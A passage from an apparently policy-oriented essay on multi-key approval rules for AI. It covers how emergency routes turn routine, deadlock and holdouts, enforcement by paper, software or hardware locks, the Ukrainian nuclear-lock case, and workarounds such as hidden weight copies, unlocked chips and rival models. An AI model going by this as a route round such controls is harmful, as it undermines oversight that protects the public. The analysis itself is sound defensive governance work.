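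Every emergency permission should also expire unless the full quorum renews it. An expiry date does little good if the person who declared the emergency can extend it. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president's declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it, which he can do alone. For more than four decades, presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

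### How the exception becomes the routine

Suppose an AI company normally requires approval from three of its five key holders, which takes three days. In an emergency, two key holders can grant a 24-hour permission within an hour. In January an intruder gets into the company's network, and two key holders use the emergency route as intended, to release extra compute for the defense. In April a team uses the same route to meet a launch date while a key holder is on vacation, and nothing goes wrong.

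By July managers plan on getting approvals within an hour, and some teams hold back a request until the deadline is close enough to call the request urgent. In October the same two key holders start granting one project a new permission every morning, so the permission never expires in practice. The other three key holders have a growing backlog of reviews and little reason to finish them, since the work under review is already done.

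| Quarter | Normal approvals | Emergency approvals | Emergency share | Reviews finished on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 19 | 1 | 5% | 1 of 1 |
| April to June | 17 | 4 | 19% | 3 of 4 |
| July to September | 11 | 12 | 52% | 5 of 12 |
| October to December | 4 | 22 | 85% | 6 of 22 |

Nobody in this hypothetical company has tried to weaken the rule, but a chief executive who wanted to bypass it would now need only two key holders to cooperate.

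The share of permissions granted as emergencies is the easiest warning sign to track. The log should also record who signed, whether the permission continues an earlier one, and when the requester first knew of the need. A request that somebody could have filed a week earlier was probably not an emergency. An outsider should get a copy of the log, because the people who benefit from the shortcut are unlikely to report it.

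The company could also close the emergency route after three uses in a quarter, until a full quorum reopens it. But an attacker could then use up the limit by staging three false alarms before the real attack, so the limit should not apply to stopping a system.

### Deadlock and the sale of consent

Deadlock makes approval too hard, which is the opposite of the problem with emergency routes. It can happen because key holders honestly disagree or because one of them wants something in return for signing. If a delay costs a company $1 million a day and all five key holders must sign, any one of them can ask for a contract or a board seat, and agreeing may cost the company less than waiting. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the company can turn to the other four. But if two key holders oppose the request on principle, the company needs all three of the others, and each of them can demand something for signing.

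Something similar happened to START, an arms-reduction treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991. When the Soviet Union broke up that December, missiles covered by the treaty were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Any of the four could block the treaty by refusing to let inspectors in. Russia would not complete its ratification until the other three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, describes how Ukraine's parliament ratified START in November 1993 but refused to commit to the NPT without security guarantees and compensation. Kazakhstan had put off joining the NPT partly to make sure it would get whatever Ukraine won, an example of how one key holder's gain from waiting gives others a reason to wait.

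In Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022), Budjeryn says that Ukraine wanted a fair deal, and rejects critics' accusation that it was haggling. She has a point, since Ukraine was giving up something valuable. Forbidding key holders to set conditions would therefore be a mistake. Aarne and Petrie note that some people would welcome this kind of leverage over AI if it made leading states share the benefits or accept more safety measures. A reasonable compromise would let key holders set written conditions about the risks of the act, which the other key holders could read, but forbid them to accept anything for themselves.

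The designer must also decide what happens while the key holders disagree. Aarne and Petrie suggest treating chips used for AI research differently from chips that run finished models. A deadlock could then hold up research while hospitals and power companies kept their AI services. A refusal would do less harm, and a key holder could demand less in return for ending it.

### Three grades of enforcement

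A leader who cannot get approval may try to remove the requirement. How hard that is depends mostly on what enforces it. The weakest requirement exists only on paper. A stronger one is built into software, but the people it restrains control that software. With the strongest, other people hold something the system needs, so the system fails closed, or stops working without approval. The times in the table are rough judgments.

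| Enforcement | Who could undo it | How long it would take | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On paper | Whoever issued the rule, or a leader who ignores it | Minutes to days, or months to repeal a law | The public if he repeals it, perhaps only a few staff if he ignores it |
| In software that its subject controls | Administrators acting on the leader's orders | Hours to weeks | The engineers who make the change, and anyone who gets automatic alerts |
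| By something indispensable that others hold | The holders, or a leader who coerces them, breaks the lock or finds a substitute | Months to years, if the lock is sound and there is no quick substitute | The holders, when requests for renewal stop |

Only a written rule required President Yoon to consult his Cabinet, and he got around it in an evening. AI companies usually enforce a two-person rule for model weights through software they control. Removing the rule currently takes several engineers, any of whom could refuse, but AI systems could eventually do that work instead.

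People can easily mistake software control for the stronger kind of control. Robert McNamara made this mistake with the locks on the Minuteman missiles, whose code Strategic Air Command could set itself.

People's power to restrain a leader also depends on whether the leader needs their cooperation once or repeatedly. A key that decrypts a model's weights gives its holders no further power once somebody has saved a decrypted copy, but if chips need a new operating licence every month, the people who issue it can later refuse.

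### The warheads left in Ukraine

The best-documented test of such a lock began when Ukraine became independent with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. According to Budjeryn, the arsenal included 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 cruise missiles, and some 2,600 shorter-range weapons. Ukraine's forces gradually took over guarding them. But *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cables carrying launch orders ran to Moscow, and that only the Russian president had the briefcase and code that could authorize a launch. According to an official American history quoted by the Cato Institute, launch codes for planned strikes remained in command centers in Ukraine, but the authority to launch stayed in Moscow.

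Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, asked for a "blocking button" that would let him stop Moscow from launching missiles from Ukraine, but in April 1992 the head of a firm that designed missile guidance systems advised that nobody could add one without Russia's consent. Instead, Kravchuk shared a spoken code with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine and was not supposed to carry out an order from Moscow without the code.

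On paper, both governments now had to agree to a launch. Moscow could have blocked one even if every soldier in Ukraine had disobeyed it, but Kravchuk's veto depended on the loyalty of one general, Mikhtyuk, which was never tested in a crisis. Ukrainian officials had told American diplomats that nearly all military personnel in the country took the oath of allegiance to Ukraine in 1992, but Budjeryn found that the top missile commanders did not take it until early 1994.

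Moscow was probably less sure of its control over the shorter-range weapons. A Russian general who oversaw nuclear weapons later wrote that Russia's own forces did not have coded locks on all their shorter-range weapons until 1993, so the weapons in Ukraine may have lacked locks too. Kravchuk halted the removal of these weapons from Ukraine in early 1992, but it resumed in April and was complete by June.

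#### How long the lock might have lasted

According to a contemporaneous TIME report, senior Russian officers estimated that Ukraine would need six months to a year to break the codes. They thought Ukraine was working mainly on the codes for cruise missiles and bombs, which could reach Russia. Some estimates from late 1993 were as short as a few months, while a later one gave 12 to 18 months for full operational control. The Belfer Center also mentions reports that Ukraine was trying to get into the control systems.

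The Russian officers had a reason to exaggerate, since alarm abroad put pressure on Ukraine to give up the weapons. But the estimates are plausible because Ukraine employed many of the people who had built the missiles. Budjeryn and Sinovets (2018) point out in *Denuclearization Again?* that one Ukrainian factory had made 46 of the missiles, and another firm had designed the guidance for the other 130. They conclude that Ukraine could have taken direct control of part of the arsenal.

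The codes might have held Ukraine back for about a year, but its dependence on Russian maintenance and materials would have lasted much longer. Warheads need regular servicing, and emergency work had to take place where they were made, according to Russia in Global Affairs. Ukraine could not enrich uranium or build warheads, and its scientists estimated in 1993 that starting enrichment would take five to seven years. The long-range missiles were also poorly suited to deterring a neighbor because they were designed to fly 10,000 kilometers or more. NTI describes what Ukraine gave up as "at most, a nuclear option".

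#### Why Ukraine gave them up

Historians attribute the decision more to politics than to the lock. Ukraine's parliament declared in 1990, before independence, that the country intended to become free of nuclear weapons. The Chernobyl disaster had turned many people against anything nuclear. Some leaders also feared that Ukraine could not be fully independent while its missile forces were tied to Moscow. In February 1993 the Foreign Ministry strongly favored giving up the weapons, arguing that keeping them had doubtful benefits and would have overwhelmingly bad international consequences. Few politicians wanted a permanent nuclear force, though some wanted to keep part of the arsenal until Ukraine had other protection.

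In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, American money for dismantling missiles and bombers, and security assurances. The last warheads left in 1996. The lock therefore allowed time for a deal that most of Ukraine's leaders were willing to make. The case is much weaker evidence that a lock would stop a leader determined to get control, because Ukraine does not seem to have made an all-out attempt.

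Ukraine's security assurances were only written promises. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and to consult if a dispute arose. When Ukraine called a meeting in March 2014, as Russia was seizing Crimea, Russia's foreign minister was in the same city but did not attend, according to Michigan Public's *Why Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons* (2022). Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

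Ukraine gave up weapons that Russia could not easily have taken by force, and in return it got a promise that Russia could break at any time. Budjeryn still thinks Ukraine was right to give them up, considering the cost of keeping them. But a state asked to put locks on its AI chips in return for similar assurances would have good reason to want something stronger.

### Ways around a lock on AI

A lock on an AI system works only for as long as it takes to complete the fastest workaround. Ukraine had few ways around the locks on the Soviet nuclear warheads it inherited, because it could not copy a warhead or get one from another supplier. A company or government trying to escape an AI lock has more options.

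The quickest way around the lock is to use another copy of the weights. A company may have backups, snapshots from training and copies on its cloud providers' servers, and an executive could set one aside before the lock takes effect. If 20 readable copies exist and each has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one leaks is 18%. The lock therefore has to cover the weights from the start of training.

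A leader with an unlocked copy of a model still needs chips to run it. A single running copy of a two-terabyte model would need about 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus a few more for working memory. Replacing a ministry or an army with AI systems would take far more chips, as would training a new model. A training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would take 69 days on 50,000 chips, but almost two years on 5,000 older, unlocked chips. Locked chips are therefore better at limiting the scale of what a leader can do with AI than at preventing him from using a model at all.

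Aarne and Petrie recommend an international registry of chip factories and of powerful chips without locks, so that nobody can secretly build up a large stock. If chips with locks went missing, the key holders could refuse to renew the chips' licences, but this would not work for older chips without locks.

People could get around an approval requirement on one model by using a rival's model. If developers publish the weights of a similarly capable model nine months later, the requirement protects for at most nine months. A government can also switch to a supplier that requires fewer approvals. It would be safer to apply the requirement to things that are harder to replace, such as the command links of an army's drones or access to the largest data centers.

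Finally, a government could change the rules, even those written into law. Forethought sees the annual defense and intelligence bills as an opportunity to add safeguards because Congress has to pass them every year, but opponents could use the same bills to remove safeguards. A president who cannot get a law repealed might stop enforcing it, or press key holders inside the country to sign. If an important key holder is abroad, repealing the law would not by itself unlock the chips.

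Suppose breaking the chips' lock would take 18 months, repealing the law ten, and waiting for an open model nine, but the chief executive has a hidden copy of the weights and enough unlocked chips to use it tomorrow. The lock then delays him by one day, and strengthening it would not help until somebody had found the copy.

### Whether early adoption would last

Advocates of adopting these requirements soon hope they will survive after leaders stop needing large staffs. The case for early adoption is strongest while nobody knows who will end up in control. Forethought points out that even very powerful leaders then have reason to want protection, since a rival could seize power. If enough leaders agree to the requirements now, they can keep one another in check later.

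AI researchers also have unusual bargaining power at the moment, as their salaries suggest, and could make approval rules a condition of their work. Forethought compares them to the atomic scientists who founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945 and supported the law that put atomic energy under civilian control the following year. The scientists helped win a lasting check on the military, and a civilian agency still makes American warheads, although the armed forces had custody of the finished weapons by the late 1960s. But the law did not stop the president from becoming the one person who could order their use.

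Delaying the removal of a safeguard could be valuable in itself. A leader who had to spend a year dismantling it would need help from people who could still refuse, and the attempt would warn everyone else.

The case against is that people won the requirement through bargaining power, and may lose it when they lose that power. Once AI systems can do the work, researchers cannot use the threat of quitting, and a strike by civil servants may achieve little. AI could also make locks easier to break. If Ukraine's engineers needed a year to get control of the missiles, AI systems that did a month's thinking in a day might do the intellectual part in 12 days. AI cannot recover a secret from too few of Shamir's shares, but it might find a flaw in the device that checks them. Locks that depend on scarce equipment should last longer than locks that depend on nobody finding a flaw, because building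 new chip factories would still take time.

Foreign competition adds to the pressure to remove the requirement. Suppose a country is six months ahead of its rival and approvals make ten months of AI work take eleven. Those delays would take five and a half years to use up its lead, but a six-month deadlock among the key holders over one essential training run would use up all of it. If the lead were only one month, even routine approvals would use it up in eleven months. A government at war might then remove the requirement with broad public support. Supporters of the requirement can fairly answer that avoiding a dictatorship at home is worth a slightly slower program, but that will persuade few people who think they are about to lose to a foreign dictatorship.

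Adopting the requirement early seems likely to help while leaders still depend on many people. Once they no longer do, it would last only if some of the key holders had power that did not come from their work, such as control of territory, weapons or chip factories. Allied states and a foreign chipmaker might qualify, but a company's own engineers would not.

Contracts and software checks could be in place within months, but Ansari's estimates imply that chips with full controls would not be widespread until at least late 2031. If AI can replace most of a government's or company's staff before then, the only requirements in force may be contracts and software checks, which are the easiest for a leader to remove.
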